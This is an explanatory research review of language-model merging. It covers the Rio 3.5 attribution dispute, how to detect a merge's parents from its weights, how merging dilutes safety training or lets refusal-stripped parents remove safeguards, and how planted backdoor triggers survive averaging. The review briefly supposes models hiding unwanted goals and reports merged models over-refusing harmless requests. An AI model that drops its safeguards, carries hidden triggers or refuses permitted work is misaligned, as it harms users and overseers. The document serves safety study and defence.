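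IplanRIO's explanations differed in detail. On 15 June, the Chinese finance site 东方财富网 (2026) carried a report, *全球AI“黑马神话”一夜反转 被指套壳阿里千问*, that IplanRIO had mistakenly uploaded a merged baseline kept for comparison. Two days later, the company told the Brazilian technology site TecMundo that test files had been released early. Its statement, reproduced in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026), describes distillation as a step scheduled for after the merge. The changed model card implies that a finished model already existed, but the statement doesn't make clear whether one did.

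A wrong upload is possible, because a developer would have good reason to keep the undistilled merge for comparison. But a wrong upload doesn't explain why the original card left out Nex-N2-Pro, which would have been a parent of the distilled model too. IplanRIO attributed that separate mistake to human error.

On 20 June the model card still contained a promise of the correct model. The released merge remained in use, and a compressed copy was still available on 11 July. The copy's uploader, tarruda, describes the model only as a merge in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF* and does not mention a distilled replacement.

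Nex-AGI had an obvious interest in the result, so an independent check would be valuable. Neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda repeated the calculation, and both say so. The strongest confirmation is IplanRIO's admission, which went against its interests. But it confirms only that the files were a merge of these two models, so the exact proportions still depend on Nex-AGI's figures. Anyone who kept the original files could check the proportions with a few lines of code. Heavily compressed copies such as tarruda's, which store each weight in about 2.5 bits, are a poor substitute because compression would obscure the small differences that the test measures.

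### Whose benchmark scores were they?

IplanRIO's explanation makes it unclear which model the scores on the original card measure. If the published files were the wrong ones, the scores may belong to a distilled model that nobody outside IplanRIO had seen. If the scores came from the published files, they measure a diluted Nex-N2-Pro. The table compares the card's scores with those on Nex-AGI's *Nex N2 mini* page, which also covers the larger Nex model. The last column gives the share of Nex's gain over Qwen that Rio's advertised score kept.

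| Benchmark | Qwen | Rio, as advertised | Nex-N2-Pro | Share of Nex's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 6.0 | 23.0 | 33.6 | 62% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 76.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.4 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 109% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 57% |
| Apex (difficult mathematics) | 9.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 | 73% |

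Rio's advertised scores fall between those of its two parents on four of the five tests. On the fifth, Rio leads Nex by 0.2 points, which is less than one question on the 198-question test. This is roughly the pattern to expect from adding part of Nex's task vector, although benchmark scores needn't rise in proportion to α. The two developers may also have run the tests differently, so the small gaps mean little.

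The scores can't show which model IplanRIO tested, but they suggest that it had no general advantage over Nex-N2-Pro. If it was the distilled model, the extra training had not made it generally better than a parent that anyone could already download. The original card compared Rio with Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT models but not with Nex-N2-Pro, so readers had no way to notice this.

AkitaOnRails had separately tested both parents on a programming task, where Qwen scored 42 out of 100 and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83. That supports the idea that most of Rio's coding advantage came from Nex-AGI's training, but AkitaOnRails didn't test Rio itself.

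The merge may still have value of its own. tarruda used it as a local coding assistant and reported that it seemed to produce less reasoning than Nex-N2-Pro for similar results and didn't get stuck in loops. This is one person's impression of a compressed copy, but it fits the earlier evidence that merging can shorten a reasoning model's chain of thought.

### Licences and credit

IplanRIO was free to make the merge. Both parents carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify a work and redistribute it, including commercially. The licence has conditions, though, and AkitaOnRails lists the main ones:

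- Recipients must get a copy of the licence.
- Modified files must carry a clear notice of the change.
- Existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices must stay in place.
- If the original includes a file named NOTICE, its attributions must come along too.

IplanRIO instead released the whole model under the MIT licence and credited only one parent. It could have offered its own contribution under MIT, but it couldn't remove the licence conditions on the rest. AkitaOnRails, who is not a lawyer, calls this a poorly attributed repackaging and a possible licence problem but avoids calling it plagiarism, which seems right. It is partly unsettled how open-source licences apply to model weights, so it's not clear how a court would treat the breach.

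A merge has to meet all its parents' licence conditions at once. This is easy with two Apache parents, because one set of notices can satisfy both. But if one parent's licence forbids commercial use and the other's requires every derivative to permit it, no licence for the merge can satisfy both, however small a share either parent has. Anyone choosing parents therefore has to check their licences as well as their architectures.

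Correcting the record afterwards is also difficult. Manusagents' copy kept the original card, with the MIT licence and no mention of Nex-AGI. tarruda credited both parents in the text and changed the licence to Apache 2.0, but the automatic family tree on that page still lists only Qwen as the base model. Anyone relying on these trees would miss Nex-AGI in both copies, and such omissions also make merges hard to count.

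### Tracing other merges

The Rio case was easy because the testers had all three models and already suspected the right parent. The same approach extends to several parents:

R − Q ≈ α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ

Here each τ is the task vector of a candidate parent, and ordinary least squares gives the α's. Task vectors from unrelated tasks are nearly at right angles, so each α can be estimated almost independently of the others. Closely related candidates are harder to separate. If a merge used only one of two fine-tunes trained on similar data, the regression may split the weight between them. An unpublished parent can't be a candidate.

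DARE makes a merge look less like its parents without hiding them. If DARE drops a share p of one task vector's entries, the expected cosine between the original and thinned vectors is about

√(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this cosine is 0.32, much lower than Rio's cosines but still about a thousand times the chance level in a tensor of ten million weights. With a single parent, the method can be identified from the entries of the difference, because each is either zero or ten times the parent's change, multiplied by the merge's scaling factor. With TIES, many entries would match one parent's change up to a common factor, because TIES often keeps a single parent's value.

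Further training after a merge weakens the pattern too. If that training moves the weights r times as far as the merge did, in an unrelated direction, then a cosine that started at 1 becomes

1/√(1 + r²)

This gives 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.32 for r = 3. The fitted α stays about the same, because movement at right angles to the parent's task vector doesn't affect it. If IplanRIO released its distilled model, the component along Nex-AGI's task vector should still be there, and what remained after subtracting it would show roughly how far the new training had moved the weights.

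Layer stacking needs a different search. Stacked layers are often exact copies, so a tester can compare each layer with every layer of the candidate parents. For a model like Goliath, this would show which parent layer each of its layers came from.

Someone could try to avoid detection by reordering a model's hidden units, which is one of the symmetries that make unrelated models hard to average. The tester would then have to align the models before subtracting their weights. None of these tests works on a model whose owner serves it without releasing the weights, so outsiders have to rely on its behaviour, as in the identity questions. Weight tests also miss distillation, because a model trained on another's outputs can acquire the other model's skills, and even its name, without sharing the direction of its task vector.

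### Can a fine-tune resist merging?

A developer who wants to share a fine-tune without letting others merge it can use the same symmetries as a defence. For example, the developer can multiply an attention head's query matrix W by an invertible matrix A and publish

W′ = WA

with the key matrix adjusted to match. Averaging the model with other fine-tunes of the same base would then mix weights with different meanings.

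This would probably stop somebody who feeds the files into ordinary merging software. It is much weaker against someone who understands it, because the base model is public. The fine-tune's original W is close to the base model's matrix W₀, so the attacker can solve

W₀A ≈ W′

for A by least squares and then undo it. Reordered units are just as exposed, since each one still resembles its counterpart in the base. The more closely a fine-tune resembles its base, which is part of what made it easy to merge, the more accurately an attacker can remove the disguise.

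A stronger defence would change what the model learns, so that a real loss barrier separates it from its relatives. Nikolich and colleagues' DPO fine-tune had such a barrier by accident and was still their best model, so resistance to merging need not reduce ability. But a barrier that stops plain averaging may not stop someone who looks for a way round it. A fair test of such a defence would give an attacker the base model and some computing power, then compare their best merge with a merge of the undefended fine-tune.

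Even a perfect defence against merging would not prevent other kinds of reuse. If Nex-AGI had made Nex-N2-Pro impossible to merge, anyone could still have downloaded the whole model and published it under a new name.

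## What happens to safeguards and hidden behaviours in a merge?

Merging weakens a model's safeguards when another parent lacks them, but usually does much less harm when every parent descends from the same safety-trained model. The same arithmetic can restore lost safeguards, though this sometimes makes the model much less useful. Behaviours secretly planted in one parent can also survive a merge, although averaging with enough unaffected models weakens them.

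### How averaging dilutes safety training

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests. Relative to the pretrained model θ₀, this is one more weight change, s. Suppose one parent has the safety training and a skill a, while the other went straight from the pretrained model to a skill b:

θ₁ = θ₀ + s + a

θ₂ = θ₀ + b

average = θ₀ + ½s + ½a + ½b

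Averaging a safety-trained model with one that has had no safety training keeps half of s, the weight change from safety training. With one safety-trained parent among n, the average keeps 1/n of s. If both parents are instead fine-tuned from the safety-trained model θ₀ + s, with changes a and b, their average is θ₀ + s + ½a + ½b. This keeps all of s, so the safeguards weaken only if a or b damages them. Some fine-tuning is meant to damage them. For example, deliberately removing a model's refusals makes a change close to −s, and merging that model in at weight λ leaves about (1 − λ)s.

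The formula gives the size of a weight change, not the number of refusals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured behaviour directly by merging the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B back towards their pretrained versions. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell as the pretrained share grew and levelled off near the pretrained models' scores, at about 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, so merging weakened the safeguards without removing that knowledge.

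The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the pretrained model is already public and sets a "Safety Floor". This argument is reasonable for knowledge but doubtful for behaviour. A pretrained model often continues a question instead of answering it, whereas a merge can keep much of the instruction-tuned model's ability to follow instructions. If the merge has also lost that model's refusals, it could be more useful to a malicious user than either parent.

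### Does one bad model still spoil the bunch?

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues gave merged models a fixed set of harmful prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers. They found that naive merging made an aligned model less safe. Their remedy was to generate synthetic safety data and optimise each merge on it. This account follows the summary in *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

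In a larger test, Ma and colleagues then merged either a mathematics adapter or an "uncensored" fine-tune into each of three instruction-tuned models. The fine-tune's refusals had been removed by editing its weights directly. They merged each combination using four methods and five weights, which produced 120 merged models. Each was given 400 harmful requests, and a response counted as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

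| Base model | Harmful answers before merging | With the mathematics adapter | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The slogan holds for an uncensored parent. With a harmless parent, the result depends on the base model, and Mistral's weak safeguards failed under either merge. The apparent improvement from the mathematics merge came mostly from how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text, so it isn't a real gain in safety. A harmless parent can also do some damage, as when merging an ordinary instruction-following fine-tune into Qwen raised its rate from 20% to 28%. All three base models date from 2024, so these rates may not carry over to the newest open-weight models.

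Asking each question only once also misses many harmful answers. When Ma and colleagues used an automated attack to search for wording that drew them out, the rate of harmful answers from Qwen's mathematics merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38% on a sample of 50 requests. Llama's stayed at or below 12%. The researchers rightly conclude that merges which look safe can be fragile, but the experiment is better evidence against testing with fixed prompts than against merging in harmless skills, because the merging didn't cause the fragility. Unmerged Qwen gave harmful answers to 48% of the same requests under the same attack. A Gemma 2 9B merge rose from 2% to 60% under a different attack, compared with 64% for the unmerged model.

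Reasoning models pose a different problem, because the parent that reasons best may have weaker safeguards. *ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) merged a safety-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. HarmBench scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is safer.

| Model | HarmBench | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned parent | 0.08 | 69.4% |
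| Reasoning parent | 0.46 | 87.2% |
| Linear merge | 0.31 | 50.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 0.40 | 62.2% |
| TIES | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| ReasonAny | 0.08 | 86.3% |

The linear and task-arithmetic merges lost most of the safety tuning and much of the reasoning ability. On another harmfulness test, both scored worse than either parent, so a merge's score doesn't have to fall between those of its parents. The TIES merge had stopped producing sensible output, which is the only reason TIES looks like the safest method in the table.

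ReasonAny requires no training, but it uses gradients to choose which weights to merge. It takes the weights that matter most to the safety parent's task and the reasoning parent's weights with the smallest gradients, leaving out any weight on both lists. The merged model matched the safety parent on HarmBench and nearly matched the reasoning parent on GSM8K, but it scored 33% on the harder AIME competition problems, compared with the reasoning parent's 60%.

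### When refusal drowns out judgement

A merge can dilute other training instead of safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the small model Gemma 3 1B and merged them with equal weights. One had learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests.

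| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The linear merge halved the refusal task vector but kept 92% of the refusals, while the grading skill almost disappeared. The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, partly because its training set was about 29 times as large. Where the two vectors had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

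The difference in training-set size doesn't fully explain the low grading accuracy. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on a set as small as the grading parent's, the linear merge's grading accuracy was still only 10.5%. DARE with TIES raised it to 20.0%, but that merge refused only 29.2% of attacks. Both accuracies are below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four levels, so the merges had probably stopped giving grades in the expected form, and the test may overstate how much recognition they lost.

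Still, the result is evidence that safety is not always the fragile part of a merge. A strongly trained tendency to refuse can survive averaging and override finer judgement, so that the merged model refuses harmless requests.

### Adding the safeguards back

If fine-tuning has removed part of s, somebody can try to add it again. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version RESTA. They model a damaged fine-tune as the aligned model plus a useful change τ, minus some amount λ of a safety vector, and then add the vector back at strength γ:

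θ_repaired = θ_aligned + τ − (λ − γ)·δ_safe

If γ equals λ, the damage cancels. If γ is larger, the model ends up with more safety training than it started with.

δ_safe is hard to isolate because the difference between a pretrained model and its chat version also contains everything the model learned about being helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the chat model to comply with harmful requests, then subtracted that copy from the original chat model. This takes a small training run, but the resulting vector works on any number of fine-tunes of the same model. Across five fine-tuning datasets for Llama 2 7B, adding the vector at half strength cut harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% for adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% for full fine-tuning.

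They also report that the repaired models kept most of their usefulness. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *SafeMERGE* when they compared RESTA with their own method. The table gives their results for two models fine-tuned on school mathematics, measured by accuracy on GSM8K and the share of harmful answers on the DirectHarm test.

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful |
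|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 54.6% | 14.2% | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 77.0% | 22.1% | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| Safety vector added (RESTA) | 56.3% | 18.3% | 74.2% | 11.9% |
| Merged with the instruct model | 65.7% | 17.7% | 77.1% | 13.5% |
| Safety examples added to the fine-tuning data | 77.8% | 12.5% | 77.4% | 12.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.4% | 10.1% | 78.5% | 8.8% |

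On both models, RESTA erased over 90% of the gains from fine-tuning. *LSSF* (2026) offers a possible reason. It splits the change from harmful fine-tuning into a safety component, confined to a few directions, and one that impairs general performance. It uses only the safety component for the repair.

Merging a fine-tune with the model it came from is simpler still. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety and even improves performance on the new task. In the table, however, the merged models lost some of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning along with some of the added harm. Qwen ended up almost exactly halfway between the original and fine-tuned versions on accuracy and close to halfway on harm, as if the merge had only undone half of the fine-tuning. Llama did much better, keeping about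 three quarters of the accuracy gain and losing most of the added harm. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) also reports large safety gains for Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, with little or no loss of specialist ability.

SafeMERGE tries to avoid the trade-off by repairing only some layers. For each layer it works out a safety direction from the difference between the aligned and unaligned models, then measures the cosine between the fine-tune's change and the part of that change lying along the safety direction. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, the method replaces the layer's change with a mixture:

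ΔW = α·ΔW_fine-tuned + (1 − α)·ΔW_safe

Here ΔW_safe comes from an adapter trained on at most 2,500 safety examples. The repaired models became safer than the originals because they received this extra safety training. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data instead did nearly as well, so much of the improvement probably comes from the examples. SafeMERGE's practical advantage is that the same adapter can repair many fine-tunes of one model without retraining them. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed, but neither test would reliably detect that a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

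Ma and colleagues try to protect the safeguards before merging. They estimate the directions in which removing refusals moves the weights, then delete the component of each incoming task vector that lies along those directions. If removing refusals meant lowering the first of two weights, a task vector of (−0.9, 0.1) would become (0, 0.1), which preserves the skill in the second weight. For the uncensored Qwen merge, this cut harmful answers from 46% to 18%, slightly below the unmerged model's rate, while the mathematics score stayed at 80%.

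The method works only on the kind of damage used to build it. When refusals had been trained away rather than edited out, the task vector lay almost entirely outside the deleted directions, and the rate fell only from 47% to 45%. There seem to be many ways to remove safety training, and a safety vector describes only one of them.

### Planted behaviours

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoored parent's task vector as the sum of a clean part and a hidden part, and a merge scales both by the same factor.

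Averaging can therefore work as a defence. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested five planted behaviours in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, and measured how often the trigger produced the planted answer.

| Model | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| Affected model alone | 82–100% |
| Averaged with one clean model | 35–66% |
| All five affected models averaged with the clean one | 4–48% |
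| Clean model alone | 4–41% |

The six-model average came close to the best possible result, since even the clean model sometimes gives the planted answer by mistake. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 93%. Five of the six parents carried a backdoor, but each backdoor was different, so averaging reduced each one to one-sixth strength. The ability to judge reviews stayed at full strength because all six models shared it.

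*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse result from merging models trained for different tasks. The merge combined six CLIP image classifiers, two of which carried a backdoor. With the most accurate merging method, the trigger still worked more than 70% of the time on the affected tasks, and it also began to work on tasks whose own models had been clean. The result is probably worse because each skill comes from a single parent. If only one parent can recognise satellite images, for example, a method that keeps that skill has to keep much of that parent's weight change, including any backdoor that came with it.

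Averaging would not weaken a backdoor in the common base model. Every parent model would have it, so the merged model would keep it intact, just as it would keep safety training from a shared ancestor.

Defences that don't rely on dilution need data and more computing. Yang and colleagues look for the weights that respond most to artificial disturbances of the input and reset them to the base model's values. This lowered the trigger's success rate by 2–10 percentage points and cost about 1% in accuracy, a small improvement when the starting rate is above 70%. Other defenders have tried to subtract the hidden part as a task vector, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it is hard to separate from the weights that the normal task needs. They instead train an extra model to resist such triggers and blend it in:

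θ = θ₀ + (1 − α)·τ_merge + α·τ_resistant

They report strong suppression in image models, but the extra model takes a training run, so the defence isn't training-free.

Most of these measurements concern classifiers, where the planted behaviour is a wrong label. Arora and colleagues also report success with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A hidden behaviour that spans a long conversation or coding task could be harder to dilute and much harder to notice.

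### Honesty, sycophancy and goals

Nearly all the safety scores above count refusals or harmful answers, so they are weak evidence about a model's other traits. If one parent is more honest than another, the formula predicts that a merge will contain part of the weight change responsible, but not how honest the merge will be. The grading experiment is a reason not to guess this from refusal rates, because even two closely related safety behaviours fared very differently in the same merge.

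Researchers have begun to treat honesty separately. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares mixing training data with merging models as ways of balancing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* covers the related trait of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differs from both because a model can be accurate when asked neutrally and still give way when the user disagrees.

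HarmBench, DirectHarm and ToxiGen don't measure sycophancy or misaligned goals. It would be fairly easy to test sycophancy directly by fine-tuning one model to flatter and another to disagree when it should, merging them in several proportions, and measuring sycophancy and general ability in each merged model.

The effect of merging on a model's goals would be harder to test. The backdoor experiments are the nearest evidence, because a model that pursued an unwanted goal only in rare circumstances would resemble one with a backdoor. But the backdoors in those experiments produced wrong labels, which are far simpler than goals. A merged model that had lost abilities could also appear to have good intentions, just as the broken TIES merge appeared safe.

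### Threat or cheap repair?

The two views of merging are compatible because they apply to different people. The case for repair is strongest for a developer who has fine-tuned a well-aligned model on harmless data, still has the original, and wants the safeguards back. Selective merging can then restore or even improve refusal rates with almost no loss of skill. But most of the evidence comes from fixed prompts. Ma and colleagues tested SafeMERGE's repair of an uncensored merge against two stronger attacks. It showed an advantage under one but not the other, and they concluded that it had restored the base model's robustness without adding to it.

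Merging is most clearly a threat when somebody picks parent models for their skills without checking how they behave. An uncensored model or a lightly safeguarded reasoning model can undo much of the safety training, even if the person didn't intend it. The choice of parents can matter far more than the choice of method. In the 120 merges, the four methods differed by at most 3.5 points, while swapping the mathematics adapter for the uncensored model could raise Qwen's rate of harmful answers by around 50 points.

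Anyone who can add a safety vector can also leave it out or subtract it. These repair methods therefore protect careful developers from accidents, but they don't stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

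## Can a merged model's dangerous capabilities be predicted from tests of its parents?

Tests of the parents give a rough estimate of what a merge can do, but not an upper limit. Most merges score between their parents or slightly above the better one, but in principle a merge could score far above both on a task that needs something from each. The only published comparison of dangerous capabilities seems to be on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where merges scored up to 2.4 points above the better parent.

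### What a prediction has to get right

Suppose n parents score s₁ to sₙ on a dangerous-capability test, where a higher score means more danger, and somebody merges them with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. A safety assessor wants a number that the merge's score S won't exceed, which is harder to give than a good guess at S. There are three candidate rules:

- Weighted mean: S ≈ w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. A merge that lands clearly off this value, in either direction, refutes it.
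- Maximum: S ≤ the highest of s₁ to sₙ. A merge that beats its best parent by more than sampling error refutes it. Merges that score lower are consistent with the rule but can't prove it.
- Maximum plus a margin m: S ≤ the highest parent's score + m. A merge that exceeds the margin refutes that choice of m. If merges of many complementary parents never beat the best one, the margin is unnecessary.

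People rely on the maximum rule whenever they argue that two models which both passed a test must be safe to merge.

The weighted mean of the parents' scores does not reliably predict a merged model's score. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports on a small encoder, a model that outputs decisions instead of text. Its released weights scored 72.9% and a fine-tuned version scored 92.6%, but the model halfway between them scored 6.9 points above the mean of the two. A single merge can also score below the weighted mean on one measure and above it on another. In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, the weighted means were 38.9% for accuracy at grading harm and 44.4% for refusal rate, but the linear merge got 12.7% and 81.1%.

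Theory doesn't give a usable upper limit on a merged model's capabilities either. Song and Zheng's inequality for averaged models limits how much worse the average can be than its parents, but a safety assessor needs to know how much better it can be. The same smoothness assumption implies that the average's loss can be at most (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² below the parents' mean loss. But K is unknown for large language models, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large rise in the score on a task with many steps.

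### How a merge could beat its best parent

A merged model could answer more dangerous requests correctly than either parent if one parent usually refuses and the other usually answers incorrectly. Suppose parent A answers 10% of dangerous requests and is right 80% of the time when it does, so it scores 8%. Parent B always answers but is right only 20% of the time, so it scores 20%. A merge halfway between them on both measures would answer 55% of requests, get half of those right and score 27.5%. A merge with A's accuracy and B's answer rate would score 80%.

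Ma and colleagues found that removing refusals and adding a skill such as mathematics change the weights in almost separate directions. A merged model should therefore be able to inherit one parent's lack of refusals and keep most of the other's knowledge. This can fail if the refusal vector is large enough to dominate the merge, as it was for Choudhary and colleagues.

Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this problem because models rarely refuse them. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and 1.7% of those on chemistry, and the other models refused none. The problem is much more likely to affect tests that ask for written instructions or for work on a computer.

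The other way past the maximum is for each parent to have part of a skill. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model must get both right:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Parent B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Merge halfway between them at each step | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Merge as good as the better parent at each step | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Any merged model that succeeds more than 30% of the time at each step outperforms both parents, so it could lose almost two thirds of each specialist's skill and still be more dangerous than either.

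The example assumes that the two steps succeed or fail independently, that there are no second attempts, and that the test records only the final result. It also uses parents that are each far better at one step than the other. If one parent instead had a 90% chance at the first step and 60% at the second, and the other parent had the reverse, both would score 54% and the halfway merge would score only 56%.

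Someone with both parent models could also give step 1 to A and step 2 to B, and succeed 81% of the time without merging them. The merge is therefore no more dangerous than the two models used together, but testing each parent separately would miss the danger either way.

Merges have already combined harmless skills this way, as in the Japanese mathematics merge. Yang and colleagues merged a biomedical model with a reasoning model, and the result scored 73.46 on MMLU, above both parents. *LatentSkill* (2026) stores an agent's skills for simulated household tasks as adapters. An adapter for one kind of task solved 21 of 31 episodes, and combining it piece by piece with a complementary adapter raised this to 25. That gain is small, and a direct merge of the same two adapters solved only 20, so the result depended on the merging method as well as the parents.

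Merging seems much worse at producing a skill that neither parent has any part of. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) used a task about finding secret words. Neither parent scored above 9.5%, while a model trained on both parents' tasks together reached 23.7%. The best weighted merge recovered only about half of the jointly trained model's performance, which may still be slightly more than either parent managed. No mix of the parents' weight changes could fully reproduce the jointly trained model's weight change.

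### The one test on hazardous knowledge

The direct evidence is in the appendix of *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. The paper merged each of two instruction-tuned models with its own base model in nine proportions. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Range of the nine merges | Merges above both parents |
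|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.2% | 56.4% | 57.2–58.8% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 58.4% | 60.7–62.5% | 6 |

The paper fairly describes these scores as relatively flat, but they don't fit the maximum rule. The best Gemma merge beat its better parent by 2.4 points, and the best Qwen merge by 1.7. WMDP's biology and chemistry sections have 1,681 questions in total, and a score on that many questions is typically off by about 1.2 points, so each gap could be mostly luck. All nine Gemma merges beat both parents, which looks less like luck, but neighbouring merges have nearly the same weights and answered the same questions, so the nine results aren't independent. Comparing the best merge with its better parent question by question would help settle whether the gains are real, preferably with the merge chosen on one half of the questions and tested on the other.

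General knowledge scores rose similarly. On MMLU-Pro, the best Gemma merge scored 44.3%, 1.9 points above the better parent. The most likely explanation for the WMDP result is that merging made the model slightly better at knowledge questions of all kinds.

The same merges lost their safety training much faster than the weighted mean predicts as more of the base model was mixed in. When one tenth of the base model was mixed into Gemma, the weighted mean predicted a drop of about four points on ToxiGen, but the score fell from 86.4 to 58.2. Such a merge keeps the hazardous knowledge but may no longer refuse to share it.

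These numbers also weaken the paper's argument that a merge with a public base model is at least as safe as that base model. Every Gemma merge scored higher than its base on hazardous knowledge, and every Qwen merge scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower than its base on ToxiGen. The differences are small, but in each case the merge did worse on safety than its base.

This was a weak test of the maximum rule because one parent was the direct ancestor of the other, so the merge did not combine complementary specialists. *Primus* (2025) comes closer to doing so. It merged a cybersecurity fine-tune with the general Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at different ratios and chose one that kept about the same score on cybersecurity knowledge while raising the fine-tune's conversation score from 7.91 to 8.29 out of 10. However, its security tests measured knowledge and did not require any model to carry out an attack.

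No published study seems to compare merged models with their parents on harder tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, carrying out a cyberattack or operating autonomously. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists several biological tests besides WMDP that would suit such a comparison, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench.

### Can ordinary benchmarks stand in?

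Ordinary benchmarks are enough to show that the maximum rule is unsafe. The arithmetic of merging is the same whether or not a skill is harmful, so if merging can combine the skills of a mathematics model and a Japanese-language model, it can probably combine those of a biology model and a planning model.

Tests of the parents are much less useful for estimating how far a merged model could exceed its best parent. The Japanese merge beat its best parent by 22 points and the WMDP merges beat theirs by about 2, so the margin depends on how well the parents complement each other on the task. A dangerous project may also involve dozens of steps, and small improvements at every step would then multiply.

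Even WMDP measures dangerous capabilities only indirectly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) suggests treating a high score as a reason for fuller testing, such as having biosecurity experts try to misuse the model. In the Code World Model report, four open-weight models scored 78–86% on WMDP's biology questions, so a merge of strong models has little room to show an improvement. Scores could also be inflated if the questions leaked into training data.

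### How well can anyone predict a merge?

Researchers have made more progress on predicting whether a merge will work at all, but the obvious signals predict this poorly. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between two task vectors barely predicted how much one would reduce the other's accuracy. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and Moon, 2026) found that sign conflicts, which TIES tries to resolve, were associated with less collapse rather than more. The quality of the parents is little better as a predictor. Crisostomi found that merging fully trained specialists gave no better results than merging ones that had seen their training data only once.

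Model kinship is a similarity measure inspired by relatedness in biology. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, define it for two models as

r = sim(θ₁ − θ₀, θ₂ − θ₀)

where sim is a correlation, a cosine or a distance. For more than two models, r is the average over all pairs. They compared it with each merge's gain over the mean score of its parents, using public merges based on Mistral-7B. The correlation was about −0.5 and not statistically significant, and the p-values imply only about 15 merges. Kinship did better at predicting the size of the change regardless of direction, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.67 in strength. More distant relatives gave larger changes, for better or worse. For a safety tester this is a reason to start with distant relatives, since a close pair is less likely to produce a surprise.

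Methods that look at how the models behave on data do better. Hidekel and Raviv estimate how adding B's task vector at strength α would change model A's outputs:

change ≈ α·J_A(θ_A)·τ_B

J_A measures how A's outputs on its own task respond to a small change in each weight. Estimates made at the fine-tuned model A had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the real changes, compared with only 0.12 for estimates made at the shared base model. Fine-tuning redirects these responses within its first few dozen steps, so measuring them at the base model is not enough.

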